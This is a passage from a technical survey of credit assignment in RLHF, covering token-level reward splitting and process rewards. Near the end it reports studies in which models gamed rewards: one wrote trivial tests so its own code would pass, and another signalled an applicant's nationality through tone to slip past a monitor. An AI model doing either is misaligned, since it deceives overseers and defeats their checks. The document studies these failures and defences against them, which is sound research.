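The second is discounting. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward at the end of a 200-token response counts for only 13% of its full value when measured from the start, while earlier score changes shrink less. But with a discount, simple score changes no longer cancel. Early rises count more than late ones, so training favors responses that look good early.

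The third is the critic. Under the new rewards, an exact critic predicts $V - F$ for each prefix instead of $V$. Without discounting, PPO's surprise at a token that takes the text from prefix $s$ to prefix $s'$ is

$$\big[F(s')-F(s)\big] + \big[V(s')-F(s')\big] - \big[V(s)-F(s)\big] = V(s')-V(s),$$

exactly as before. Dividing the score therefore has no effect on PPO once the critic is exact. It can help while the critic is still poor. If the critic predicts zero everywhere and $\lambda = 0.95$, a final reward reaches a token 100 places earlier at 0.6% of its size, but a change in the prefix score reaches nearby tokens almost in full. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved for several learning algorithms that shaping gives the same updates as starting the value estimates at the potential. Paying for changes in the prefix score is thus like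 giving the critic a head start.

GRPO and REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) have no critic. RLOO subtracts from each response's score the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. If these algorithms use only the total for each response, rewarding changes in $F$ lowers every total by the prompt's own score, and that amount cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared.

### Five ways to divide the score of "Not bad"

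Suppose a prompt asks for a two-word verdict on a film. The reward model scores "Very good" at 1, "Not bad" at 0.6, "Not good" at −0.6 and "Very bad" at −1. It also scores the fragments "Not" at −0.2, "bad" at −1 and "good" at 1, and an empty response at 0. The policy starts with "Not" or "Very" equally often, then writes "good" or "bad" equally often. The table shows several ways to divide the score of "Not bad" between its two words. The last two columns show what "good" would receive in place of "bad", and how much more "bad" receives than "good".

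| | "Not" | "bad" | Total | "good" instead | Advantage of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole score at the end | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.20 |
| Prefix differences (RED) | −0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 1.20 |
| Attention weights | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.72 |
| Shapley values (SCAR) | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| Log-ratios | −0.14 | 0.43 | 0.29 | −0.77 | 1.20 |
| Sampled continuations | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.60 | 1.20 |

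**Prefix differences.** *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the reward model's final layer at every position and rewards each token by the change in score from the previous position. If "Not" moves the score from 0 to −0.2 and "bad" then moves it to 0.6, the two tokens receive −0.2 and 0.8. The method needs no extra training and little extra computation. In the paper's example, a model is asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse and answers "Yes" followed by a full sentence, and "Yes" receives the largest share of the score.

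**Attention weights.** A reward model scores a response from the last token's representation, which combines information from earlier tokens using attention weights. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) averages these weights over the last layer and gives each token the corresponding share of the score. For example, two tokens with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 receive 40% and 60% of the score. Because the weights are never negative, no token in a response with a positive score can receive negative credit.

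The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a player's average contribution over all the orders in which the players could join. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats pieces of text as the players and replaces missing pieces with blanks. In "Not bad", "Not" lowers the score by 0.2 if it joins first and raises it by 1.6, from −1 to 0.6, if it joins second, for an average contribution of 0.7. "Bad" contributes −1 if it joins first and 0.8 if it joins second, for an average of −0.1.

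An exact calculation for $N$ pieces requires scoring all $2^N$ subsets, or about a million for 20 pieces. Cao and colleagues therefore use single tokens only in very short responses, grammatical phrases in longer ones and whole sentences in the longest. They also use an approximation that adds or removes each distant group of pieces as a block.

**Log-ratios.** *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) introduced Reinforced Token Optimization, which trains one model with DPO and then uses its token log-ratios as rewards for PPO. The table assumes that DPO has reached the exact optimum with $\beta = 1$. The total is 0.31 below the reward model's score, but this gap is the same for every response to the prompt. In this ideal case, the method uses the best possible potential, the optimal value, which Klassen notes makes the remaining learning problem easy.

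**Sampled continuations.** VinePPO (Kazemnejad et al., 2024) replaces the critic with sampling. The policy writes several continuations of a prefix, and their average score estimates the prefix's value. In the example, the average is zero both from the start and after "Not", so "Not" gets no credit. *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) reports that the VinePPO work showed that ordinary critics estimate expected returns poorly on reasoning tasks.

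Sampling is accurate on average but takes a lot of computation. Suppose a 1,000-token solution has 20 steps, and the policy writes nine continuations from each, with an average length of 500 tokens. Evaluating the solution then requires generating 90,000 tokens. If half of all continuations succeed, each estimate still has a standard error of about 0.17, so only large differences between steps are detectable.

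### When a share depends on later words

RED and exact log-ratios both satisfy the shaping condition, as long as training uses undiscounted returns. VinePPO changes only the value estimates, not the reward, so it doesn't need to meet this condition. All three preserve the gap of 1.20 between "bad" and "good" after "Not".

Shapley values add up to the right total but reverse that gap. "Not" earns 0.7 when "bad" follows and −0.9 when "good" follows, but the second word's return excludes this difference, as with the penalty on "bank" in "The bank was hiring". That return is −0.1 for "bad" and 0.3 for "good", so PPO would learn to write "Not good", the worse response.

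Cao and colleagues prove that their reward has the same optimal policies as the original, but this holds for the total reward, not for the returns that PPO uses. Their method can also mix Shapley values with the ordinary final reward. In this example, mixing restores the correct order when Shapley values make up less than 75% of the mixture.

Dividing the score by attention weights has a similar problem. Chan and colleagues prove that their reward is potential-based, but the potential in their proof depends on the final score and the attention weights of the finished response, so it isn't a function of the prefix unless the prefix already determines the response. The return from a token is the final score times the share of attention on that token and those after it, so a worse response can earn a higher return if more of its attention falls on later tokens.

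The result can even change when the same constant is added to all of a reward model's scores, which should make no difference. If the constant is 10, "Not bad" scores 10.6, and "bad" gets 60% of that, or 6.36. "Not good" scores 9.4, and if its second word has an attention weight of 0.7, "good" gets 6.58, more than "bad".

The example shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they do. The risk is probably lower when the pieces are sentences, because later sentences rarely change the meaning of earlier ones as completely as "bad" changes "Not". Chan and colleagues report faster and more stable training with attention weights. Cao and colleagues report that SCAR learned faster than both standard training and attention weights on sentiment control, summarization and instruction following, and reached higher final rewards.

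Li and colleagues found the opposite on question answering, where using attention weights did worse than plain PPO. RED improved on PPO with three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Its gains with RLOO were smaller, which they attribute to RLOO's dependence on good and varied samples. Another possible reason, based on the baseline argument, is that RED has no effect on RLOO if each response counts as one action.

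Reinforced Token Optimization scored 7.5 points higher than PPO on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points higher on Arena-Hard. It matched PPO with an eighth of the data and kept improving with more, while PPO soon leveled off. But in practice a DPO model ranks responses differently from an ordinary reward model, so the two methods differ in which responses they reward as well as in when they give the reward.

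### Weighting the update instead of the reward

Several methods from 2026 leave the reward unchanged and multiply each token's advantage by a weight. If the weights average to one, some tokens receive a larger share of the same update. This reweighting is not potential-based shaping. Weights that depend on the chosen token or on later text can change the average update.

*S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether finer credit is always better. People usually judge a response by its claims, tone and other features of whole sentences, and one noisy score contains little information about each token. The method therefore divides the score among sentences first. It rewrites each sentence in several ways, measures how the reward model's score for the response changes, and estimates which changes in meaning raise it. A formula from bargaining theory turns these estimates into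 positive shares that add up to the original score. A small network then distributes each sentence's share among its tokens, within limits.

They trained Gemma 2 9B on dialogues with human preference labels and had GPT-4o-mini compare the results. Their method won about 53% of comparisons with standard training and lost 36.5%. It won 51.5% and lost 38.0% against attention weights, and won about 48% and lost 43.1% against SCAR. Their method also moved the model further from its starting point than standard training did, which may explain some of the gain.

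The ablations only partly support the preference for sentences. Versions that weighted tokens without dividing the score among sentences were less stable early in training, especially with aggressive settings. But the full method won 54.5% of comparisons with the sentence-only version and about 49% with the token-only version, so the token-only version came closer to matching it. When a reward model was the judge, the sentence-only version came closer.

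**Reward-model gradients.** Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, ask how the score would respond if the policy made a particular token more likely. They compute the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to its input at each position. From this they estimate $C_t(b)$, the gain from writing candidate token $b$ rather than an average candidate. Let $u_b$ be this gain multiplied by $p_t(b)$, the policy's probability for $b$, and divided by $\sigma$, GRPO's scale for the rewards. If the policy wrote token $a_t$, that token's credit is its own $u$ minus the policy's average $u$:

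$$d_t = u_{a_t} - \sum_b p_t(b)\,u_b.$$

After "Not", suppose the estimated gains are 0.6 for "bad" and −0.6 for "good", with probabilities of 0.5 each and $\sigma = 1$. The sum is then zero, so "bad" has a credit of 0.3 and "good" has −0.3. A response of $T$ tokens with advantage $A$ gives each token the new advantage

$$\tilde A_t = A \cdot T\,\frac{e^{A d_t/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{A d_k/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ is set so that no weight exceeds a limit, usually 4. Tokens with high credit get more of the increase in a good response, and tokens with low credit get more of the decrease in a bad one.

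These weights add information that a baseline cannot. Suppose a token has high credit but makes no difference to the final score, so its advantage is +1 half the time and −1 half the time. With a weight of 2 in good responses and 0.5 in bad ones, its average weighted advantage is +0.75 instead of zero, so the gradient acts as a second reward. This can speed up learning if the gradient is informative, but it also gives the policy another way to exploit errors in the reward model.

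| AlpacaEval win rate | GRPO | With gradient weights |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base model | 37.39% | 49.57% |
| Qwen3 14B, instruction-tuned | 72.80% | 73.66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base model | 9.73% | 12.58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 21.61% | 27.08% |

Training took only 5.7% to 9.1% more GPU time. The gain for instruction-tuned Qwen3 is smaller than the standard deviation between training runs, which was 1.59 points. The method also needs a reward model that uses the same tokens as the policy.

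A language model that writes database queries may receive separate rewards for using the right format, writing a query that runs, and getting the right result. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces MRTPO, a method that sends each reward mainly to the tokens it concerns. MRTPO gives the model the information behind every reward, such as an error message or a reference query, and recomputes its next-token probabilities for the response it has already written. It then repeats this without the information for one reward. MRTPO treats the tokens whose predictions change most as the most relevant to that reward.

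If $q_{k,t}$ measures this change for reward $k$ at token $t$, and $\bar q_k$ is its average over the response, the token's weight is

$$w_{k,t} = 0.5 + 0.5\,\frac{q_{k,t}}{\bar q_k}.$$

A token with ten times the average relevance gets a weight of 5.5, and one with no relevance gets 0.5. In one response, the model queried a table as "telefone" when its name in the database was "phone". Most of the penalty for the failed query went to the wrong name, and the credit for correct format went to the formatting tags.

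Zhai and colleagues compared MRTPO with GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately but gives all tokens in a response the same advantage. MRTPO raised average accuracy on database queries from 67.32% to 68.60% with a 3-billion-parameter model and from 71.55% to 73.15% with a 7-billion-parameter model. On IFBench, which tests whether models follow unfamiliar instructions, it raised the share of prompts with every instruction satisfied by 2.4 points with a third model and 3.2 points with a fourth.

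On tool use, MRTPO and GDPO had almost the same final results, but MRTPO learned much faster. After ten training steps, MRTPO's model used the required format in 97% of test cases, compared with 2% for GDPO's. Each MRTPO training step took 10% to 20% longer. MRTPO works only with rewards whose criteria can be described in text, which rules out a reward for length, for example.

As a control for both gradient weights and MRTPO, researchers shuffled the weights within each response, which kept the same mix of large and small weights but assigned them to the wrong tokens. The AlpacaEval score for Qwen3 14B fell from 49.57% to 32.62%, below GRPO. Accuracy on database queries fell from 73.15% to 71.03%, slightly below GDPO. The gains therefore depend on which tokens receive the larger weights.

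### Scores for unfinished text

Hu and colleagues also tested RED, starting from the same Qwen3 14B base model. RED scored 13.21% on AlpacaEval, compared with 37.39% for GRPO. One possible cause is that training a reward model on finished responses does not ensure that it scores prefixes sensibly.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that such a reward model can give prefixes arbitrary scores. For example, it could score every prefix zero, or score prefixes far below finished responses. The second case would be consistent with the mostly negative early outputs reported in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*.

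Rashid and colleagues studied systems that use prefix scores to choose each token as the model writes, without further training. Arbitrary scores do serious damage in these systems because each one directly affects a choice. They are less harmful in training because, by the baseline argument, even absurd prefix scores leave the average update unchanged when returns are undiscounted. If every prefix scores zero, RED becomes the standard reward.

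The protection does not cover noise. If the final score is always 0 or 1 but prefix scores vary between −5 and 5, the returns vary far more than with the standard reward. The protection also does not apply if the algorithm credits a token only with its own score change and ignores later ones. Either problem could explain RED's poor result with GRPO, although the experiment does not show the cause.

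SCAR is more vulnerable to scoring errors because its reward model has to score text full of blanks, which also differs from anything in its training data. These errors do not cancel out as a baseline would. Attention weights avoid this problem because they come from the finished response.

One remedy is to train the reward model on prefixes. Rashid and colleagues cut each pair of responses to the same length and labeled the beginning of the preferred response as the better one. This label is sometimes wrong, since a preferred response can start badly. But with enough data, the difference between two prefix scores can be converted into the probability that one prefix belongs to the preferred response. A difference of 1.1 means a 75% chance. Guiding text generation with this reward model worked better than earlier guidance methods and about as well as training with PPO or DPO.

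### Whether records can show which choice mattered

A more basic objection is that the record of a model's output and score may not be enough to determine whether a choice helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with a small example. Suppose an agent can query a main database or a backup. It always uses the one named in a status message, which is the main database half the time and the backup the other half. Every task succeeds, but the record omits the message.

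In one possible world, the main database always works and the backup fails whenever the message says "main". If the database were chosen at random, the main one would succeed every time and the backup half the time, so the effect of choosing the main database is +½. In another world, the backup always works and the main database fails whenever the message says "backup", so the effect is −½. Both worlds produce identical records, so no method can determine from those records alone whether the choice deserves credit or blame.

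The example depends on a hidden message that influences both the choice and the result. When a model writes a single response, its next token depends only on the prefix and a random draw, so if the record contains the full prefix, comparing enough responses reveals the token's effect, as in a randomized experiment. The objection is therefore much stronger for agents that work with websites, files and other programs whose state the record may leave out.

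Zhang shows that one can estimate the effect of an agent's choice between two actions by restoring the state before the choice and running both actions from it. If the same rules govern what follows, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of that effect. VinePPO's continuations come close to this for plain text, though Zhang notes that even feeding the same prefix back into a model can introduce small differences. A test of an agent must also restore the external environment, such as the contents of a database.

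Attention weights, gradients and log-ratios may be useful, but they do not test whether changing a token would change the outcome, and calling them "credit" does not establish that it would. Even a valid test requires specifying what the token is compared with. The effect of "bad" compared with "good" differs from its effect compared with the policy's average next word, so a token has no single true credit value.

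### The case for one score per response

Ahmadian and colleagues found that one-action training did at least as well as its per-token version, which still poses a challenge to all these methods. Their argument relies partly on the fact that once the model chooses a token, the next prefix is certain.

Later reasoning models show more clearly that dividing the score among tokens is not necessary for learning, because their responses are much longer. DeepSeek-R1 learned extended reasoning from GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and Zhang reports that its responses to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, average about 23,000 tokens.

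Averaging explains much of this success. Suppose a phrase appears in 400 responses and has no effect on the result. If each response's advantage is equally likely to be +1 or −1, the advantages mostly cancel, and their sum is typically about 20 in either direction. If another phrase also appears in 400 responses but 60% of them succeed, its sum is about 80. The useful phrase stands out even though every token in a response received the same advantage. Rare phrases and decisions need many more samples to stand out.

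Poor token weights can hurt training. Lafuente-Mercado trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH with five ways to weight the tokens. All the runs used LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the model's original weights fixed.

| Weighting | Correct on first answer | Correct in at least one of four |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all tokens | 62.0% | 67.5% |
| By how unlikely the token was | 52.0% | 65.0% |
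| By how much it reduced uncertainty | 60.0% | 70.0% |
| By how far its probability had moved | 56.5% | 67.0% |
| By the add-on's effect on the network (ARCA) | 59.0% | 68.0% |

Each method had only one training run and 200 test problems, so differences of two or three points mean little. The ten-point drop for weighting unlikely tokens is more notable. The second, third and fourth methods concentrated most of the update on a small fraction of the tokens. Lafuente-Mercado argues that LoRA causes such distortions, so failed tests of token weights under LoRA may be weak evidence against the idea. Hu and colleagues also used LoRA, but their gradient weights still improved on equal weights. Those weights draw on the reward model, which contains information about quality that the policy's own probabilities may lack.

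## Rewards for individual reasoning steps

A reader can often check one line of a mathematical solution, but would struggle to judge whether a single token deserves credit. A score for an intermediate step is a process reward, and a score for the final result alone is an outcome reward. A step score can mean that the step is correct, that it makes success more likely, or that a supervisor approves of it. These criteria often produce similar scores, but a policy can learn different behavior depending on which one is used.

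### Two errors that cancel

Suppose a model has to solve $10 - 2x = 4$ and writes two lines:

1. Subtract 10 from both sides: $-2x = 6$.
2. Divide both sides by −2: $x = 3$.

The first line should end in −6. Dividing 6 by −2 gives −3, so the second line also has a sign error, and the two errors cancel. The answer is correct and earns the full outcome reward of 1.

Suppose the policy solves this problem 80% of the time when it starts from scratch, but only 30% of the time when it continues from the wrong first line. Suppose also that the supervisor checks that each operation is sensible and that the answer fits the equation, but overlooks the signs.

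| | Line 1 | Line 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, given the line before | 0 | 0 |
| Change in the chance of success | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Supervisor's approval | 1 | 1 |

The second error gets the most credit for progress because it repairs the first. Training on that score would make the policy more likely to write $x = 3$ after an equation that doesn't imply it. The approval scores depend on the supervisor, and a stricter one would reject line 1.

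Instructions for human labelers usually mix these meanings. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) counted a step as a major mistake if it was incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the solution. A true statement that leads to a dead end can therefore be a mistake. The labeling guide in *VersaPRM* (2025) accepts such a step if the approach is logical, but rejects a step that takes extensive effort to verify, even if it is true.

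### Wrong reasoning behind right answers

Uesato and colleagues ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. They measured the rate of wrong final answers and the rate of reasoning errors, which is the share of correctly answered problems in which people found at least one wrong step.

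The researchers trained one policy by reinforcement learning from final answers alone and another to imitate worked solutions written by people. They also trained an outcome reward model on whether the final answer was right, and a process reward model on 9,856 step labels from people. For each test problem, they sampled 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

| Training | Choice of solution | Reasoning errors | Wrong answers |
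|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 19.8% | 23.5% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Final answers only | Outcome model | 12.4% | 16.6% |
| Imitation | Outcome model | 4.4% | 14.8% |
| Imitation | Process model | 3.5% | 14.1% |
| Imitation, then outcome model as reward | Outcome model | 3.4% | 12.7% |
| Imitation, then process model as reward | Process model | 3.8% | 12.9% |

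Training on final answers alone produced almost as many correct answers as imitation did, but more of its correct answers came from bad reasoning. In one solution, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reached the right number.

The two reward models, however, gave nearly the same results. The outcome model's step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a bad step was easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers. The reasoning error rates are noisy, because they come from 200 solutions per model and the raters often disagreed. The best policy's rate was 0% counting only errors that both raters marked, and 6.8% counting errors that either marked.

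### Ranking finished solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels, on harder problems and with far more data. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. A model based on GPT-4 generated the solutions. Labelers stopped at the first wrong step, so a correct solution gave the process model no more information than it gave the outcome model.

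Lightman and colleagues compared three ways of picking the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems. The process model's choice was correct for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome model and 69.6% for majority voting. The process model also did best on 234 recent exam questions in science and mathematics, with 72.9% correct, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

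The process and outcome models had trained on different solutions. The researchers had sent labelers mostly wrong solutions that the current process model rated highly, while the outcome model trained on a much larger random sample. They therefore ran a smaller experiment in which all the new reward models trained on the same solutions, with the large process model replacing the human labelers. Step labels again gave the best results at every data size. The large process model's verdicts on whole solutions came second, ahead of automatic answer checking, which accepts solutions that reach the right answer through faulty steps.

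Lightman and colleagues used both reward models only to rank solutions from a fixed model, so their result doesn't show how reliable a process reward model remains when a policy learns to score well on it. Their suggestion that safer supervision can also perform better is based on this ranking test.

### Labels from sampled continuations

Human labels for individual steps are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaces them with an automatic measure of a step's potential to lead to the right answer. A model called the completer writes several continuations from the step. The soft label is the share that reach the known answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does, and 0 otherwise.

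The hard label is lenient, so the wrong first line in the algebra example would usually count as good. A continuation from that line succeeds 30% of the time, so the chance that at least one succeeds is $1 - 0.7^4$, or 76%, with four continuations and 94% with eight. Wang and colleagues found the same effect when they labeled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations from a 70-billion-parameter completer, but less accurate with more continuations. The labels in their training data were probably less accurate too, because they came from a smaller completer and eight continuations.

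The process model still improved training. The table shows the accuracy of two 7-billion-parameter models after PPO with a reward either at the end of the solution or after every step.

| | Before PPO | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, GSM8K | 66.6% | 70.8% | 73.2% |
| Llama 2, MATH | 19.2% | 20.8% | 21.6% |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 77.9% | 81.8% | 84.1% |
| Mistral, MATH | 28.6% | 31.3% | 33.0% |

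The process reward model lost its advantage over majority voting after it was used to train the policy with PPO. Before PPO, using the reward model to choose among Mistral's samples gave correct answers to 37.3% of MATH problems, compared with 35.1% for majority voting. After PPO, the reward model reached 41.1% and majority voting 42.3%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy and suggested training the two in alternation.

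### Rewards for progress

Math-Shepherd scores a step by the chance of success after it, so the score reflects the quality of both the step and everything before it. Suppose a step lowers the chance from 0.60 to 0.55, while a step in another solution raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. The first step gets the higher score even though it made success less likely. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewards each step for the change it makes in the chance of success.

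They measure this change with a second policy, the prover. Let $Q^\mu_h$ be the chance that prover $\mu$ completes the solution correctly after step $h$, and $Q^\pi_h$ the same chance for the policy in training. Each step's weight in the update is

$$Q^\pi_h + \alpha\,\big(Q^\mu_h - Q^\mu_{h-1}\big),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the progress reward.

If the policy were its own prover, the progress reward would add no information. Ordinary training with a baseline already weights each step by its advantage, which is the policy's own progress. Adding $\alpha$ times that quantity multiplies the average update by $1+\alpha$ without changing its direction.

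A prover that is too strong doesn't help either, because it can recover from almost any step. One way to make a prover is to let the policy try $K$ times and keep the best attempt, which turns a success rate of $p$ into $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose one candidate step leaves the policy with a 10% chance of success and another with a 30% chance. With $K=4$, the prover's chances are 34% and 76%, so the gap grows from 20 to 42 points. With $K=32$, they are 97% and almost 100%, and the gap shrinks to 3 points. When Setlur and colleagues used these scores to guide a search for solutions, they got the best results with $K=4$.

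In reinforcement learning with Google's Gemma models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, progress rewards gave about 7% higher accuracy than outcome rewards alone and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the larger policy. When the researchers instead rewarded a strong prover's chance of success itself, the policy learned only to rephrase the question.

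The gain depends on whether the algorithm also credits each step with the progress made in later steps. Setlur and colleagues credit each step only with its own progress under the prover. If they added all later progress, the prover's chances of success would act only as a baseline, as in potential-based shaping, and would not affect the average update. Crediting each step separately lets the prover contribute information but gives up the guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Setlur and colleagues prove that the prover helps most when its scores differ widely among the policy's possible steps without conflicting with the policy's own chances of success.

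### Step rewards learned from final answers

PRIME, which Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, needs neither step labels nor sampled continuations. It trains a reward model to predict whether each finished response is correct. The score is the log-ratio of the probabilities that two language models assign to the response, and PRIME uses the score's token terms as rewards. *BioPRM* (2026), which trains step checkers for biology lab protocols, notes that such implicit step rewards require a reward model of this form.

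PRIME uses only final answers as labels, so developers can keep training its reward model on the policy's latest responses. This addresses the problem that Math-Shepherd's fixed reward model had after PPO. Cui and colleagues report that PRIME learned 2.5 times as fast as training on outcomes alone. In the ideal case, PRIME's token scores measure progress, so like other progress scores, they would credit the second sign error.

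### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without process rewards

Math-Shepherd came partly from researchers at DeepSeek, but in January 2025 the company's paper on DeepSeek-R1 listed process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts. The paper gives three reasons:

- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and human labels do not scale.
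- A learned process reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes extra resources and complicates the training process.

DeepSeek still considered such models useful for ranking finished responses, as in Lightman's experiment, and for guiding a search. But it judged that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning did not justify the extra computation.

Not all of the reasons apply to every later method. PRIME avoids the first two because it scores tokens and uses only final answers, but a policy could still exploit its learned reward model. The success of DeepSeek-R1 shows only that step rewards are unnecessary where a program can check the answer. The paper offers its reasons as practical lessons and reports no controlled comparison.

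### Whether outcome feedback needs more data

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that, under their assumptions, learning from outcomes instead of rewards for individual steps increases the number of examples needed by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

The theorem assumes that the outcome is a sum of hidden step rewards, each of which depends on the current state and action. It also assumes that the recorded data cover the states and actions that a good policy would reach. An example shows why totals can then be enough. Suppose two beginnings of a solution, with hidden rewards $a$ and $b$, lead to the same state, from which two endings with hidden rewards $c$ and $d$ are possible. If the data contain three of the four combinations, the fourth follows:

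$$b + d = (a + d) + (b + c) - (a + c).$$

The individual rewards remain unknown, but a learner needs only the totals to choose the best solution.

The assumptions are hard for language models to meet. If the state is the full prefix, different prefixes are always different states, so covering every state means covering every complete response. That makes learning hard with either kind of feedback, unless the network generalizes across equivalent prefixes. A polynomial factor can also be large. If it were the square of the number of steps, 100 steps would multiply the data requirement by up to 10,000. The theorem also concerns the best possible algorithm, and GRPO may do much worse.

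The theorem also assumes that step rewards and outcomes measure the same thing. When a developer cares about valid reasoning as well as correct answers, step labels contain information that outcomes lack, because a solution whose two sign errors cancel out has the same outcome as a flawless one.

Jia and colleagues also proved that any policy's advantages are valid step rewards, because they sum to the outcome reward minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. This supports Setlur's choice to reward progress rather than the chance of success.

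### Step rewards in 2026

Researchers are still actively studying step rewards, but learned step judges (process reward models) have not become a reliable main reward. *VeriGate* (2026) calls relying on them in that role problematic because policies exploit their systematic errors. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that in earlier tests, existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than general language models asked to critique each step.

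Newer judges often write out their reasons before they score a step. *PRO-Step* (2026) uses such a judge for questions that require searching for documents, where a step must be both logical and supported by the retrieved text. The paper notes that most research still concerns formal reasoning, where correctness is easier to check. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned judge with programs that check whether each step's output has the declared form. A policy can't pass such a check through persuasive wording, but a step with a well-formed output can still be a poor choice.

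The main growth is in training agents. Of the 56 methods in Zhang's survey, 31 concern agents or a mix of agents and reasoning, 4 concern teams of agents, and 21 concern reasoning alone. An agent's action is seldom simply right or wrong. For example, opening a file may be useful or a waste of time, depending on what it contains. Developers therefore estimate an action's value from the eventual result or use another model to evaluate it.

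In *Scaling Multiagent Systems with Process Rewards*, Li, Ren and Yan (2026) took the second approach. They trained teams of three agents using scores from a larger model, the coach, which rated every action from 0 to 10. The coach received the agent's role, input, action and any tool output. If one agent failed because an earlier agent had not saved a file, the coach could give the low score to the earlier agent. On 30 competition problems from AIME 2025, accuracy rose from 49.2% before training to 66.7% at the best checkpoint with Qwen3 4B, and from 24.2% to 29.2% with a smaller model. Choosing the best checkpoint on the test problems probably inflates these gains.

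On data-analysis tasks, a bias in the coach's scoring seems to have affected what the agents learned. Success on classification tasks rose to 56.2% and then fell to its starting level of 43.8%, while performance on regression tasks (predicting a number) kept improving. The coach had scored actions in regression tasks 0.5 to 1.8 points higher, and Li and colleagues suspect that the agents exploited this. There were only six test tasks, so the evidence is limited.

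### Plans that an overseer cannot follow

Judging steps may also be safer, as Uesato and colleagues argued in 2022. An outcome reward reinforces any plan that produces a high score, including one that no person understands. For example, an assistant trained to raise users' total satisfaction could learn to steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead evaluate each action when the assistant takes it, the action gets no reward for any later change it causes in users' preferences. Lightman and colleagues likewise considered process supervision inherently safer.

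The argument works only if each action's reward depends on the judgment of that action alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning also credits an action with every later reward. A policy can then learn to take an early step that looks harmless to the overseer but makes it easier to score well on later steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. It requires at least two steps that earn a high reward together but not separately.

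Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), does not pass later rewards back. It credits step $t$ only with that step's own reward:

$$r_t = r^{I}_t + r^{A}_t.$$

Here $r^I_t$ is any immediate reward, and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The policy can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways whose value the overseer recognizes in advance. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training with MONA gives an agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step.

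### The same rewards with different results

In the first experiment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem, then wrote a program. Another model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score was the share of Gemini's tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests had a weight of 0.1.

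Suppose the model's program would pass 60% of a thorough set of tests and 100% of a trivial set. Both test sets are correct, so they receive the same score in the first step.

| | Reward for tests | Reward for program | Credit for tests, ordinary training | Credit for tests, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Trivial tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training encourages the trivial tests, while MONA neither encourages nor discourages them. In the experiment, ordinary training led to trivial tests, high measured rewards and poor programs. MONA produced lower measured rewards, but the programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to start out as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task to improve much.

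In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten version to accept or reject it. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. For a Welsh applicant, whom it should accept, it favorably described a small surplus of income over expenses. For an English applicant with the same finances, it wrote that the surplus left "very little disposable income".

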